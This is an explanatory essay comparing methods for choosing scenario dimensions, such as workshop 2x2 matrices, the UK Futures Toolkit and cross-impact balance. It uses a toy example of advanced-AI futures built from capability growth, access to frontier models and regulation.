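# How methods for choosing scenario dimensions compare, and what this shows about scenarios of advanced AI

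## What scenario dimensions are and how a method for choosing them can be judged

A scenario is a description of a possible future, usually told as a story, that people write to prepare for a decision or to loosen their own expectations. According to Hughes (2011), in *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*, Herman Kahn is generally credited with bringing the word from the film industry into policy work. Kahn studied nuclear conflict at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Companies, governments and research groups have since adopted the practice, and they usually write several scenarios together. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) collected 77 definitions from the literature and counted the words in them. They found wide agreement that a scenario concerns the future and forces outside its users' control, is possible and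 plausible, takes the form of a narrative, and belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. Only about a fifth of the vocabulary they counted concerned the set and the differences within it. Those differences are the subject here, because whoever writes a set of scenarios has to decide how they will differ.

A small set of scenarios about advanced AI might describe each future by three factors: capability growth (fast or slow), access to frontier models (concentrated in a few hands or diffuse) and regulation (strict or light). Each factor, together with its short list of possible outcomes, is a *descriptor*. Three descriptors with two outcomes each give eight combinations, which together form the *scenario space*. Real spaces are much larger. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) points out that five uncertainties with three outcomes each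 already yield almost 250 combinations. No reader can use 250 stories, so scenario developers select a few.

A *scenario dimension* is an uncertainty whose different outcomes distinguish the scenarios in a set. When it forms one side of a matrix, it is called an axis. Suppose a team makes capability growth and access the axes of a 2×2 matrix and writes one story for each of the four cells. The team may hold regulation at "light" in all four stories, or each writer may mention it where the plot needs it and leave it vague elsewhere. Either way, an official deciding on a licensing law cannot learn from the set how the law would fare under fast and under slow growth. Using growth and regulation as the axes would give the official that comparison, but a company deciding whether to publish its model could no longer compare different levels of access. Teams usually choose the dimensions before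 they write any stories, and this choice determines which questions readers can use the set to answer.

People choose scenario dimensions in several ways. In the workshop tradition of *intuitive logics*, participants discuss driving forces and usually pick two. In *cross-impact balance* (CIB), experts score how outcomes promote or hinder one another, and an algorithm finds the combinations whose outcomes support one another. A *Delphi* survey polls experts anonymously over several rounds, and *scenario discovery* searches many runs of a computer model for the conditions under which a policy fails. A newer idea is to start from *cruxes*, the questions whose answers would change an expert's view of a larger question or reduce a disagreement between experts. Ranking these methods requires stating what they should be good at.

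### Consistency, diversity and usefulness

*Consistency* is the degree to which the parts of a scenario can hold together without contradiction. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, treats it as a relation in which one thing is consistent with another under a stated criterion. One possible criterion is coexistence, meaning that two outcomes can occur together. Another is causal, as in cross-impact balance, where the influences among all the outcomes must favour those in the scenario. A combination can meet one criterion and fail the other, and Kosow leaves open whether users would sense a contradiction where a formal test finds one.

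The simplest measure is based on whether outcomes can coexist. The AI example has twelve pairs of outcomes, four for every two descriptors, and a panel of experts can mark each pair as compatible or contradictory. Suppose the panel objects only to diffuse access with strict regulation, arguing that no state can enforce strict rules on models that anyone can download. Two of the eight combinations contain that pair, so removing them leaves six.

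This check applies to single scenarios. Kosow adds three levels at which contradictions arise: between the scenarios of a set, which should share their assumptions about causes; between a story and its accompanying figures; and between the model of the world behind the story and the one behind the figures. For example, a story of fast capability growth would contradict an accompanying table of stagnating computing power, even if the story's outcomes were consistent with one another.

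*Diversity* is the degree to which the scenarios in a set differ from one another and cover the scenario space. Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller argue that futures research should always rest on the "whole picture" of relevant futures, and they don't consider a study futures research if it collects only the facts that favour one future. One way to measure a set's diversity is to count the descriptors on which each pair of scenarios differs and take the smallest count. The table applies both measures to three possible sets of four scenarios.

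| Set of four (growth / access / regulation) | Smallest difference between two scenarios | Scenarios with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| **Matrix:** fast/concentrated/light, fast/diffuse/light, slow/concentrated/light, slow/diffuse/light | 1 descriptor | 0 |
| **Spread-out set:** fast/concentrated/strict, fast/diffuse/light, slow/concentrated/light, slow/diffuse/strict | 2 descriptors | 1 |
| **Filtered set:** fast/concentrated/strict, slow/concentrated/strict, fast/diffuse/light, slow/diffuse/light | 1 descriptor | 0 |

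Consistency and diversity conflict even in this toy case. Only two sets of four scenarios have a smallest difference of two descriptors, and each includes a scenario that combines diffuse access with strict regulation, which is inconsistent. A consistent set of four must therefore include at least two scenarios that differ in fewer than two descriptors. The matrix has no contradictions because it never includes strict regulation. The choice of measure also matters, since averaging the differences instead of taking the smallest gives the filtered set the same score as the spread-out set (two descriptors), even though the filtered set never combines concentrated access with light regulation.

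*Usefulness* is the effect of a scenario set on its users' understanding, judgements or decisions. George Wright, a scenario researcher at Strathclyde Business School, lists three common aims of scenario work: to understand the causes behind events, to challenge conventional thinking in an organisation, and to improve decisions by testing strategies. One way to measure whether scenarios improve decisions is to have users choose among policy options and give their reasons, both before and after reading the scenarios. Assessors then score both answers without knowing which came first. Counting how many users changed their minds would be easier, but it would not show whether their decisions had improved.

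A consistent and diverse set of scenarios may still be useless. A European Environment Agency report notes that well-crafted scenarios can fail to influence policy as intended when they present irrelevant information, lack the support of the people concerned or have no proper place in the organisation. Some failures come from the design of the set. Bishop and colleagues recall that practitioners used to write a best case, a worst case and a middle case, but stopped because clients almost always chose the middle one and so missed the point of the exercise.

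Kosow documents a case in which the people involved knowingly gave up consistency. A project on Lima's water management up to 2040 had used cross-impact balance to build four scenarios, but at the end it dropped the computed structure of one of them to keep the scenario group's support for the set. Most of the people Kosow interviewed about this project and a German one did not think much in terms of consistency. Kosow also reports a more principled objection to requiring consistency, from research on transitions, which is that an inconsistency in a complex system can point to where change will come from. Diffuse access under strict regulation, for example, may be unstable, and a ministry might want to study it for that reason. A method that removes every such combination therefore loses some usefulness, though how much is an empirical question.

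### Plausibility and forecast accuracy

Kosow regards consistency as necessary for a scenario to be plausible, but not sufficient. For example, a scenario could have all governments agree within a month to halt frontier research, so that growth is slow, access concentrated and regulation strict. Its parts would be consistent with each other, but few readers would believe it.

Plausibility also differs from probability. As Spaniol and Rowland explain, writers in the intuitive logics tradition reason about causes rather than odds, and a scenario is plausible if a reader can entertain the way it comes about. Plausibility therefore depends partly on impressions, which can mislead. In *Improving scenario methodology*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, Wright, Meadows and colleagues (2017) describe the worry of one contributor, McKiernan, that detailed near-term scenarios that draw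 on memories of the past may seem more plausible than they should, compared with scenarios with a longer horizon. Adding an outcome to a scenario can also never make it more probable, yet people often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. High plausibility ratings may therefore reflect vivid writing or familiarity more than a good choice of dimensions.

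Forecast accuracy is also a poor test, because the four scenarios in a matrix exclude one another and at least three must turn out wrong, whatever method produced them. Kosow calls consistency a substitute for empirical validation, which scenarios cannot have because what they describe does not yet exist and because they do not claim to be true. Later events can still show whether the actual outcome fell within the range covered by the whole set. This check also requires a limit on the number of scenarios, since a set of all eight combinations would always pass.

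### Which evidence counts for how much

Most of the scenario literature describes how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, observe that the literature rarely has a robust or standardised way to support that claim. The existing evidence varies considerably in strength.

The weakest arguments for a method are those based on its features. For example, it is reasonable to expect an algorithm to produce more consistent scenarios than a workshop group because it examines every combination. But the algorithm relies on scores that experts supply, and if they score carelessly, it will select combinations that fit those scores even if they are wrong.

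Re-analysis of published scenarios is better because it tests scenarios that groups have actually produced. A researcher translates the scenarios into descriptor outcomes and applies a formal test, as Schweizer and Kriegler did with the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, an example that Kosow discusses. However, the test often comes from one of the methods being compared. Using cross-impact balance to judge workshop scenarios, for example, puts the workshop method at a disadvantage. Re-analysis can also reveal a lot about the scenarios' consistency and diversity without showing whether they are useful.

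User ratings come from the people the scenarios are meant for, and they are easy to collect. They are hard to interpret, though, because participants who have worked on a set of scenarios for two days have some reason to think well of it, and they seldom see the set that another method would have produced from the same material.

In a controlled experiment, the researcher randomly assigns people to different methods, or to different scenario sets, and compares what they do. Random assignment evens out the differences between participants on average, which the weaker kinds of evidence cannot do. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) argue for such studies in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, citing a pressing need for evidence that foresight tools are effective. In a later reply to commentators, Derbyshire and colleagues mention three controlled experiments related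 to scenario planning that they ran in the same project. Experiments are usually artificial, since the tasks tend to be short and participants tend to have little at stake.

Scenarios are meant to inform decisions, so later decisions and events are the most direct evidence of how well a method works. If many comparable organisations had used different methods and then decided well or badly, their record would be better evidence than any experiment. But Oliver (2023) describes as tenuous the evidence that scenario work has carried through into organisational strategy, and the European Environment Agency, which reviewed 52 pieces of research on scenario planning, complains of a shortage of research on its influence. A single success story proves little, because nobody knows what the same managers would have decided with different scenarios. A well-run experiment therefore currently deserves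 the most weight in comparing methods. Long experience in the field can add to this evidence only where someone has recorded it in a form that allows comparison.

### What the older reviews compare

The well-known reviews of scenario methods carefully classify the methods but do not judge which is best. Huss and Honton asked in the title of a 1987 paper what style of scenario planning one should use. According to Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, they identified three major schools: intuitive logics, cross-impact analysis and trend-impact analysis, which adjusts the projection of a trend for events that might disturb it. This classification is based on how practitioners work. Planners can use it to see which tools exist, but it does not establish which school's scenarios serve their users better.

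Hughes reviewed thirteen such typologies, including Huss and Honton's, and identified the distinctions that recur. They concern the method (intuitive or formal), the aim (learning or decision support), the structure (a chain of events or a snapshot), the scope (focused or panoramic) and the content (possible, probable or preferable futures). Van Notten (2003) and three co-authors, whose typology is one of the thirteen, similarly sort scenarios by project goal, process design and content. All of these are features of scenarios or projects, and none of the recurring distinctions concerns how well the scenarios turned out.

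Bishop and colleagues compiled the most thorough catalogue of scenario methods. They began with the methods that the University of Houston had gathered over thirty years of teaching scenarios, then searched the literature and the web and asked practitioners on mailing lists for more. They sorted what they found into eight categories with 23 variations: judgement, baseline projections, elaboration of fixed scenarios, event sequences, backcasting (working backwards from an imagined end state), dimensions of uncertainty, cross-impact analysis, and modelling. They wrote partly out of frustration that the 2×2 matrix had, in their view, become so dominant that most practitioners did not know it was one of about two dozen techniques.

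Their comparison covers starting points, processes, products, advantages, disadvantages and difficulty. The difficulty scores are averages of the three authors' own ratings on a scale from 1 to 4. The matrix received 2.6, and morphological analysis, which allows any number of uncertainties with any number of outcomes, received 2.3. Yet elsewhere in the paper they call morphological analysis more complicated than the matrix and say this makes it less common. Perhaps they meant that a matrix is hard to do well, since the rating combines the difficulty of learning a technique with that of carrying it out properly. There is no way to tell with only three raters and no data on performance.

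The lists of advantages and disadvantages are more instructive because they contain testable claims. Bishop and colleagues think it almost impossible to characterise the uncertainties of the future fully with two dimensions, or to make valid estimates of how every outcome affects every other, as the computer-aided methods require. They also suspect that all methods in the uncertainty category are less creative, because participants may leave out developments that nobody yet regards as uncertain. Each of these claims is a good reason to compare the methods, but the paper does not do so. Nearly two decades later, Hines (2026), in *Methodologies in Futures Studies and Foresight*, sees practitioners converging on the main steps of a foresight project and diverging in how they carry them out, which Hines considers healthy, so the number of variants to compare is still growing.

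### The main confound

The call for papers behind the 2017 special issue invited empirical studies that compare variants of the scenario method. Wright and colleagues group the eighteen accepted papers under four headings: the development process, enhancement of the method, combination with other methods, and decision making. Many of the papers illustrate an improved procedure with a case study, which can show that the procedure is workable but not that it works better than an alternative.

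This is partly because scenario projects vary so much. Crawford quotes Thomas Chermack, a scenario researcher, who says research of this kind is difficult because consultants usually customise the exercise, and methods, timespans and contexts vary from project to project. Two projects that differ in method nearly always differ in other ways too.

Suppose an AI company holds a one-day workshop with twenty managers and an experienced facilitator, and uses a 2×2 matrix to produce four stories. A university team then spends three months on the same subject, questions twelve academics, runs an algorithm and publishes six scenarios as a table. Readers rate the table as more consistent and the stories as more helpful. The method may have caused both results, but the academics may also have known more than the managers, and the facilitator may have been unusually good. The university team also had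 more time to remove contradictions, and most people would rather read a story than a table. Because the panel, facilitator, time and format all changed along with the method, no statistical analysis of these two projects can separate their effects.

A *head-to-head comparison* avoids this by applying two methods to the same question under matched conditions and judging the results by the same measure. To compare methods for choosing dimensions, a researcher could give both methods the same list of descriptors, randomly assign experts from one pool to each method, and give both groups equal time. The same writers would then turn each selection into the same number of stories of the same length, and raters would judge the stories without knowing which method produced each set.

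Some conditions are hard to match across methods because they are part of the method. Scoring every influence between outcomes takes time, so a one-day limit would handicap cross-impact balance, while three months would give a workshop more time than it normally uses. A fair study would probably report results both for equal hours and for the time each method ordinarily takes. Participants also differ, since a researcher looking for cruxes needs experts who disagree, whereas a company holding a workshop mostly invites its own staff. If the crux-derived dimensions then do better, the reason may be the participants rather than the method. Only a study that used the same mixed group of people for both methods could separate these explanations.

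## The case for letting workshop participants choose

When an organisation commissions scenarios, the workshop participants usually choose the dimensions. The usual technique is the 2×2 matrix. According to Bishop and colleagues, Pierre Wack created it at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s, and books by Peter Schwartz and Kees van der Heijden popularised it in the 1990s. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, point out that the intuitive logics tradition behind the matrix has no formal axioms, and that practitioners have published versions with anywhere from five to fifteen or more steps (the standard version has eight).

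### From driving forces to two axes

Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, a set of slides, describe the eight stages as follows:

1. The team agrees on the issue of concern, the procedure and how far ahead the scenarios will look.
2. Participants write down driving forces, first alone and then as a group.
3. They sort the forces into clusters, test the clusters in discussion and name them.
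4. For each cluster, they define two extreme but highly plausible outcomes.
5. They place the clusters on a matrix of impact and uncertainty and pick the two, A and B, that combine the most of both.
6. They define the extreme outcomes of these two (A1 and A2, B1 and B2), which frame four scenarios.
7. They list broad descriptors for each scenario.
8. Sub-groups write the storylines, including the main events, their order and why they happen.

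The dimensions take shape in stages 3 to 5. By then there may be more than a hundred sticky notes, since the samples in the slides are numbered up to 124. Clustering makes such a list manageable. One cluster in the slides combines eight forces, including interest rates, land zoning, the supply of cheap brownfield sites and developers' interest in the inner city. The cluster is named "level of growth in inner city housing", which is a single quantity that can be high or low.

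This treats the eight forces as though they moved together. But interest rates could fall while the council refuses to release land, and a housing association might need a scenario in which both happen. Another group might have put interest rates under the national economy. Participants work out such questions by drawing arrows to show which forces influence others. Cairns and Wright (2018), in *Advanced Methods in Scenario Development*, concede that participants often draw these arrows loosely, since the process doesn't define "cause".

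In stage 4 the team defines two extreme outcomes for each cluster, because the method explores the limits of what is possible. The outcomes should also be plausible, which Wright and colleagues describe as a matter for social negotiation, in which the group settles what it finds broadly reasonable. The group's shared assumptions therefore limit how extreme the outcomes can be. One criticism in the slides is that the scenarios will be plausible but not very surprising, because participants reason forward from familiar causes and from issues in the news. A later experiment with "plausible" and "surprising" extremes examined this tendency.

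Stage 5 ranks the clusters by impact and, separately, by uncertainty. A force with high impact and a predictable course goes into every scenario as a fixed element instead of becoming an axis. An uncertainty therefore cannot become a dimension if the participants don't recognise it as uncertain. In the AI example, a team convinced that capabilities will grow fast would assume this in all four scenarios, however strongly outside experts disagreed. Meissner and colleagues, whose technique Wright and colleagues review, look for this error by asking outsiders to rate the same factors. They call a factor a blind spot if the insiders rate both its impact and its uncertainty significantly lower than the outsiders do.

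The method also includes a check that the two axes, A and B, are independent. If the team finds one of the four combinations implausible, it concludes that A and B are not independent. It can then merge them into one factor and use a third factor, C, as the other axis. *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) quotes this check from a 2011 textbook by Wright and Cairns.

Suppose a team has picked access and regulation as its axes for AI and, like the earlier panel, objects to combining diffuse access with strict regulation. It merges the axes into one, running from concentrated and strict to diffuse and light, and adds capability growth as the second. The result is the filtered set from the AI example. The merger removes the implausible cell, but it also removes a plausible one, concentrated access with light regulation.

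### How a vote settles the choice

*The Futures Toolkit*, a UK government guide for policy teams, spreads the choice of scenario dimensions over two workshops. In the first, participants write driving forces on sticky notes and place them on a matrix of importance and certainty. Each group then marks its three to five highest priorities with coloured dots. The worksheet *Driver Mapping* (2024) schedules just under two and a half hours for this workshop.

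The worksheet for the second workshop, *Scenarios* (2024), starts from the forces in the important and uncertain quadrant, ideally at least ten. Groups of four to eight people restate each force as a continuum between two opposite outcomes. The facilitator has these axes sorted into two categories, such as technological and social, and the groups discuss which matter most. Each person then votes for one axis in each category, and the two winners become the sides of the matrix. These steps take 45 to 60 minutes, about as long as participants then spend describing the four futures.

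The procedure is quick and anyone can follow it, but its rules influence the result. Ten axes form 45 possible pairs. Once the facilitator has sorted them into two categories of five, only 25 pairs remain, because the group must choose one axis from each category. If a group's two most important uncertainties are AI capability growth and access to frontier models, and both count as technological, the group has to replace one of them with the most popular social axis. The toolkit recommends independent categories so that the scenarios will contrast with one another, which is a sensible aim but a different one from finding the two most important uncertainties.

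The vote can also produce a winner with little support, because the worksheet includes no run-off. With twenty voters and five axes in a category, an axis could win with five votes, even though three quarters of the group preferred something else.

Teams can combine several factors into one broader axis instead of choosing a single factor. The toolkit's example is a government project on how British society might change by 2050. Its vertical axis, growth and technological progress, combined the cost of low-carbon transport, investment in new housing and productivity growth. A combined axis covers more factors, but teams have to assume that those factors rise and fall together. The worksheet's sample pandemic matrix shows how this assumption can fail. One end of its horizontal axis combines a short pandemic, decisive responses, fast vaccine development and no recurrence, and the other end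 reverses all four. COVID-19 brought vaccines within a year and then repeated waves of infection, so it has no clear place on this axis.

### What participants know and what they will act on

Wright and colleagues defend letting workshop participants choose when a problem is "wicked", meaning that the people involved hold conflicting values and may not even agree on what the problem is. An outsider can't rank the uncertainties of such a problem by impact without first deciding whose view of the problem to use. In the AI example, the official and the company would rank access and regulation differently. The case for the workshop therefore doesn't require a vote to find the objectively most important uncertainties. The managers taking part also know which decision is coming, which options are still open and which investments they could not reverse. An academic panel would have to guess at much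 of this.

Participants also bring knowledge that a questionnaire would probably miss, because its designer has to think of the questions in advance. In the housing example, a planning officer may know which sites the council is about to release, and a lender may know which projects banks have stopped financing. Each could report this in a survey if asked, but they may see how the two facts affect each other only when they argue about where to put a sticky note. Wright and colleagues make a similar point about an accountant and an engineer, who understand causes differently and need to make these differences explicit.

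The strength of this argument depends on the mix of participants. The basic method usually draws on senior managers from a single organisation, and Wright and colleagues expect these managers to have similar views of the world. More sophisticated projects bring in outsiders with expert knowledge or unconventional but authoritative views, whom practitioners call "remarkable people", to challenge the team.

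Practitioners probably care most about the argument from ownership, which is that people act on scenarios they made themselves. The 2019 review cites Franco and Montibeller, who argue that participation increases commitment to carrying out what a group decides, and Bowman, who holds that scenario work changes mindsets only in those who take part in the storytelling. Dammers, van 't Klooster and colleagues (2019) give similar advice, based on experience at the PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, in the agency's guidance for scenario developers, *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy*. They recommend identifying the main users at the start, so that these users can contribute and will use the result.

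Participants' commitment does not always outlast the workshop. Wright and colleagues describe a project in which senior members of several organisations agreed on a list of actions and accepted personal responsibility for them. Months later, there was little or no evidence of follow-up. The researchers did not attribute this only to pressure of work, and noted that people senior enough to join such a project may still not make policy. *Making scenario interventions matter*, an article about projects involving people remote from central decision-making, also considers how the powerful might respond to what these participants want. Participants' sense of ownership seems to help most when they also have the authority to act.

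Wright, Bradfield and Cairns (2013) are also cautious about the link with action. In *Does the intuitive logics method*, they find a strong case that the method is designed to improve understanding and challenge conventional thinking, but no strong case that it directly addresses decisions. They consider the term "scenario planning" a misnomer.

Even if the ownership argument is right, it supports participation in general more than it supports a vote on the dimensions. Participants who are given two well-chosen dimensions and spend a day writing the stories may feel that the scenarios are theirs, or they may resent having had no say in what the stories are about. To test this, a researcher would have to keep the writing process the same and vary only who picks the dimensions.

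The group process also has weaknesses. Wright and colleagues note that junior participants may keep unpopular opinions to themselves in front of senior managers, and that nothing in the basic method prevents this. Roth and colleagues cite Chermack and Coons, who fear instead that equal input from everyone leads to "regression toward the mean". These problems are opposites, but in both cases the group will probably not choose an unusual uncertainty that only one person takes seriously.

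Practitioners have developed remedies in which sub-groups attack one another's scenarios as devil's advocates, or develop rival versions and debate the assumptions behind them. The 2019 review reports a study in which Schweiger and colleagues compared both techniques with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Participants rated the two adversarial techniques higher for the quality of the outcome and for how well they brought assumptions into question. Because these are participants' own ratings of group decisions, they provide little direct evidence about scenarios. More importantly for the choice of dimensions, the procedure in the slides has sub-groups criticise scenarios after the team has fixed the axes, so the critics can improve a story about fast growth and diffuse access but cannot change the dimensions behind it.

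Wright and Goodwin's "backwards logic" method changes an earlier step. Participants list their organisation's objectives, imagine extreme success and extreme failure in each, and then ask what could cause them. A company might start from a collapse in its cash flow and work back to public alarm about the safety of a product, a force that participants might not otherwise have listed. Participants still choose, but they start from what they stand to gain or lose rather than from the trends they already have in mind.

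### What the axes mean to the people who use them

For *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique*, van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006) followed professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research for two years as they built and applied scenario axes. They found three coexisting interpretations of the axes, as a backbone, as a building scaffold and as a foundation. They did not find that the axes served as a shared structure that aligns people's different views of the future, which is how scenario theorists often present them.

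The metaphors differ in how much authority they give the axes. If the axes are a backbone, they run through the finished scenario, and every story must stay in its quadrant. If they are a scaffold, the writer may drop them once the story works without them. If they are a foundation, they stay but leave open much of what is built on them. Suppose the writer of a slow-growth AI scenario wants to add a sudden breakthrough halfway through. A colleague who sees the axes as a backbone will call this an error, while one who sees them as a scaffold may think it is the best part of the story.

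The study covered only one institute, whose professional staff would probably agree on their tools more than a group of managers would. It also doesn't establish that the scenarios got worse. Some may have improved because their writers abandoned axes that no longer helped. Still, the study shows why methods are hard to compare, since two teams can choose the same dimensions and produce sets of scenarios that differ on other dimensions.

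Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, found a related split among scenario planners within the intuitive logics tradition. Some treat the matrix as a grid and others as a set of frames, and each interpretation has advantages and drawbacks. A grid locates futures by their coordinates, so choosing the right variables for the axes is very important. Frames are ways of looking at a situation, so the axes are good enough if the four views differ enough to make people reconsider their own, even if another pair of axes would have explained more. Ramirez and Wilkinson argue that the matrix looks simple, which makes it attractive but hides this difference. A company that wants to test a strategy against distinct conditions probably needs a grid, while one whose managers all expect the same future may get more from frames.

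### What two axes leave out

The usual objection to the 2×2 matrix applies mainly to its use as a grid. Roth and colleagues observe that the standard process collects many factors, ranks them and then builds the scenarios from only two. Another factor can replace one of the axes, but the method doesn't allow a third axis. The UK worksheet recommends ten uncertainties. With two outcomes each, they form 1,024 combinations, so each cell of the matrix stands for 256 of them.

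Some of the other factors still enter the scenarios, because in stage 7 the participants write descriptors into the four quadrants, and many of these come from clusters that were not among the final two. But a factor added this way does not vary systematically across the scenarios, so readers cannot use the set to compare that factor's outcomes, as with regulation in the AI example.

Roth and colleagues also argue that the two-axis format itself leaves out scenarios. Their example is a matrix that Bodrožić and Adler published in 2022 on the digital transformation of the economy. One axis runs from laissez-faire to proactive public policy, and the other from management through business processes to management through collaboration. Roth and colleagues treat the four ends as separate factors that can each be present or absent. This gives sixteen scenarios, only four of which are in the original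 matrix. In one of the missing scenarios, all four factors are present. An entrepreneurial state competes with private entrepreneurs in a laissez-faire economy, and firms combine both styles of management. In another, which Roth and colleagues call a null scenario, none of the factors plays a role. They value it as a reminder that the chosen factors may turn out not to matter.

The figure of 75 per cent is less damaging than it looks, because all sixteen scenarios come from the two original axes. The exercise therefore recovers none of the factors that a workshop would have discarded. It shows that the ends of an axis are often not true opposites, which a team could correct by defining them better. Roth and colleagues accept that a 2×2 matrix is enough if its distinctions are exclusive and exhaustive, and they recommend their own approach mainly where the matrix seems to oversimplify.

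Defenders of the matrix can reply that people can only use a small set. Wright and colleagues cite research on how few concepts the mind can process at once, and the UK toolkit warns that there are always more scenarios than an exercise can reasonably include. Dammers and colleagues normally limit a study to the five to seven strongest driving forces, because each additional force makes the analysis more complex and adds less to the explanation.

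This reply justifies using a small number of scenarios, but not a small number of dimensions. Four scenarios can differ on three descriptors, as the spread-out set in the AI example does, or on seven. The reply also doesn't show that four is the right number of scenarios. Dammers and colleagues report that clients may ask for four quadrants automatically when two or three scenarios would suit them better.

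A better argument for two axes is that they make scenarios easy to compare. A reader who remembers the axes can reconstruct the whole set, and can compare fast growth with slow growth while access stays the same. In the spread-out set, any two stories differ in at least two descriptors, so the reader cannot attribute the contrast between the stories to any one descriptor. For a group that has a day and one or two uncertainties that clearly dominate its decision, easier comparison may well justify leaving out other factors.

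The argument is weaker where five or six uncertainties matter about equally and influence one another, as many people would say is true of advanced AI. A team could then keep all of them and still write only four stories, but it would have to decide which four. Ten uncertainties with two outcomes each allow about 45 billion sets of four scenarios, and a workshop can discuss only a few.

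## The case for computing which combinations hold together: cross-impact balance

A computer can check far more combinations than a workshop can discuss, if it has a rule for telling good ones from bad. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed one such rule, cross-impact balance (CIB), in 2001 for a study of the liberalisation of European electricity markets. *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) traces the disagreement over formal methods back to the first decades of scenario work. Herman Kahn held that scenario writers should simply think about the problem, because formal techniques get in the way of intuition. Olaf Helmer, who helped develop the Delphi survey and inspire the first cross-impact techniques, wanted formal methods both for collecting experts' knowledge and for building scenarios from it.

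Weimer-Jehle's argument for formal methods begins with the limits of human reasoning. Ten factors can influence one another in 90 ways, and in a typical project about half of these influences matter. Someone composing a scenario intuitively would therefore have to weigh about 45 relationships at once, but the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can reliably handle about seven interacting elements.

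Vanessa Schweizer, who with Kriegler re-analysed the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, likens a scenario workshop to a conference of experts about a case, and CIB to a simple formula for predicting how a patient or an offender will turn out. Weimer-Jehle endorses the analogy. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether experts or such formulas predict better, and the evidence favours the formulas. The analogy is incomplete, because psychologists could check both kinds of prediction against what the patients or offenders later did, and scenarios allow no such check.

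### From pairwise scores to consistent scenarios

A CIB analysis has five steps:

1. The team lists descriptors, typically 10 to 20, and gives each of them two to four outcomes that exclude one another.
2. Experts judge how each outcome of one descriptor directly affects each outcome of another. They usually score the effect from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no influence. The scores form the cross-impact matrix.
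3. A program takes one combination of outcomes. For every outcome of every descriptor, including those outside the combination, it adds the scores that the outcome receives from the rest of the combination. The sum is the outcome's impact score.
4. The program compares each chosen outcome with its rivals, the other outcomes of the same descriptor. The combination is consistent if every chosen outcome scores at least as high as all its rivals.
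5. The program repeats the test for every combination, or uses a search procedure if there are too many.

Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, states the test as an inequality. Let zᵢ be the outcome that scenario z contains for descriptor i, and let Cᵢⱼ(k, l) be the score for the effect of outcome k of descriptor i on outcome l of descriptor j. The scenario is consistent if, for every descriptor j and every outcome l of that descriptor,

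**Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)**

where the sums run over all descriptors i other than j. The left side is the impact score of the chosen outcome, and the right side is that of a rival. A tie passes, and Weimer-Jehle describes a scenario as marginally consistent if at least one of its outcomes only ties with its best rival.

Weimer-Jehle also recommends that the scores for one outcome's influence on all the outcomes of another descriptor add up to zero, so that whatever promotes one outcome hinders others. The algorithm works without this convention, because only the differences between those scores matter and adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the result. The convention mainly forces experts to be clear about which outcomes an influence works against.

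The 2009 paper illustrates the method with five acquaintances who can each agree with a statement, disagree or remain indifferent. Their opinions can combine in 243 ways, of which two are consistent. Everyone is indifferent in the first, and two people agree and three disagree in the second. Tom and Ray don't influence each other directly, but they hold the same opinion in both scenarios because of influences that pass through other people. A workshop group that discusses one influence at a time could easily miss this, because it has no simple way to add up all the influences.

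### The AI example

Suppose a panel scores the three descriptors of the AI example as follows. In each cell, the first number is for the first-named outcome, and the other outcome gets the opposite sign. The scores are invented, but each has a possible rationale. For example, fast growth might favour concentrated access because few companies can afford to keep up, and strict regulation might favour it because large companies can bear the cost of compliance.

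| Outcome in the scenario | Effect on fast / slow growth | Effect on concentrated / diffuse access | Effect on strict / light regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | – | +2 / −2 | +1 / −1 |
| Slow growth | – | −1 / +1 | −2 / +2 |
| Concentrated access | +1 / −1 | – | +1 / −1 |
| Diffuse access | −1 / +1 | – | −1 / +1 |
| Strict regulation | −1 / +1 | +1 / −1 | – |
| Light regulation | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | – |

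The combination of fast growth, concentrated access and strict regulation is consistent because each outcome scores at least as high as its alternative. Fast growth receives +1 from concentrated access and −1 from strict regulation, so its impact score is 0, which ties with slow growth. Concentrated access receives +2 and +1 from the other two outcomes, so it scores 3, against −3 for diffuse access. Strict regulation receives +1 from each of the other two, so it scores 2, against −2 for light regulation.

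The next table gives the impact scores of the chosen outcomes in all eight combinations. The alternative to each chosen outcome has the same score with the opposite sign, so a combination fails if any of its three scores is negative.

| Combination (growth / access / regulation) | Growth | Access | Regulation | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast / concentrated / strict | 0 | +3 | +2 | Yes |
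| Fast / concentrated / light | +2 | +1 | −2 | No |
| Fast / diffuse / strict | −2 | −3 | 0 | No |
| Fast / diffuse / light | 0 | −1 | 0 | No |
| Slow / concentrated / strict | 0 | 0 | −1 | No |
| Slow / concentrated / light | −2 | −2 | +1 | No |
| Slow / diffuse / strict | +2 | 0 | −3 | No |
| Slow / diffuse / light | 0 | +2 | +3 | Yes |

Only two combinations pass under CIB. The earlier panel, which asked whether outcomes could coexist, objected only to diffuse access with strict regulation and kept six. Four of those six fail under CIB because it requires combinations to be stable as well as possible. For example, fast growth with concentrated access and light regulation is possible, but according to these scores both the growth and the concentration create pressure for stricter rules, so the combination would not be stable.

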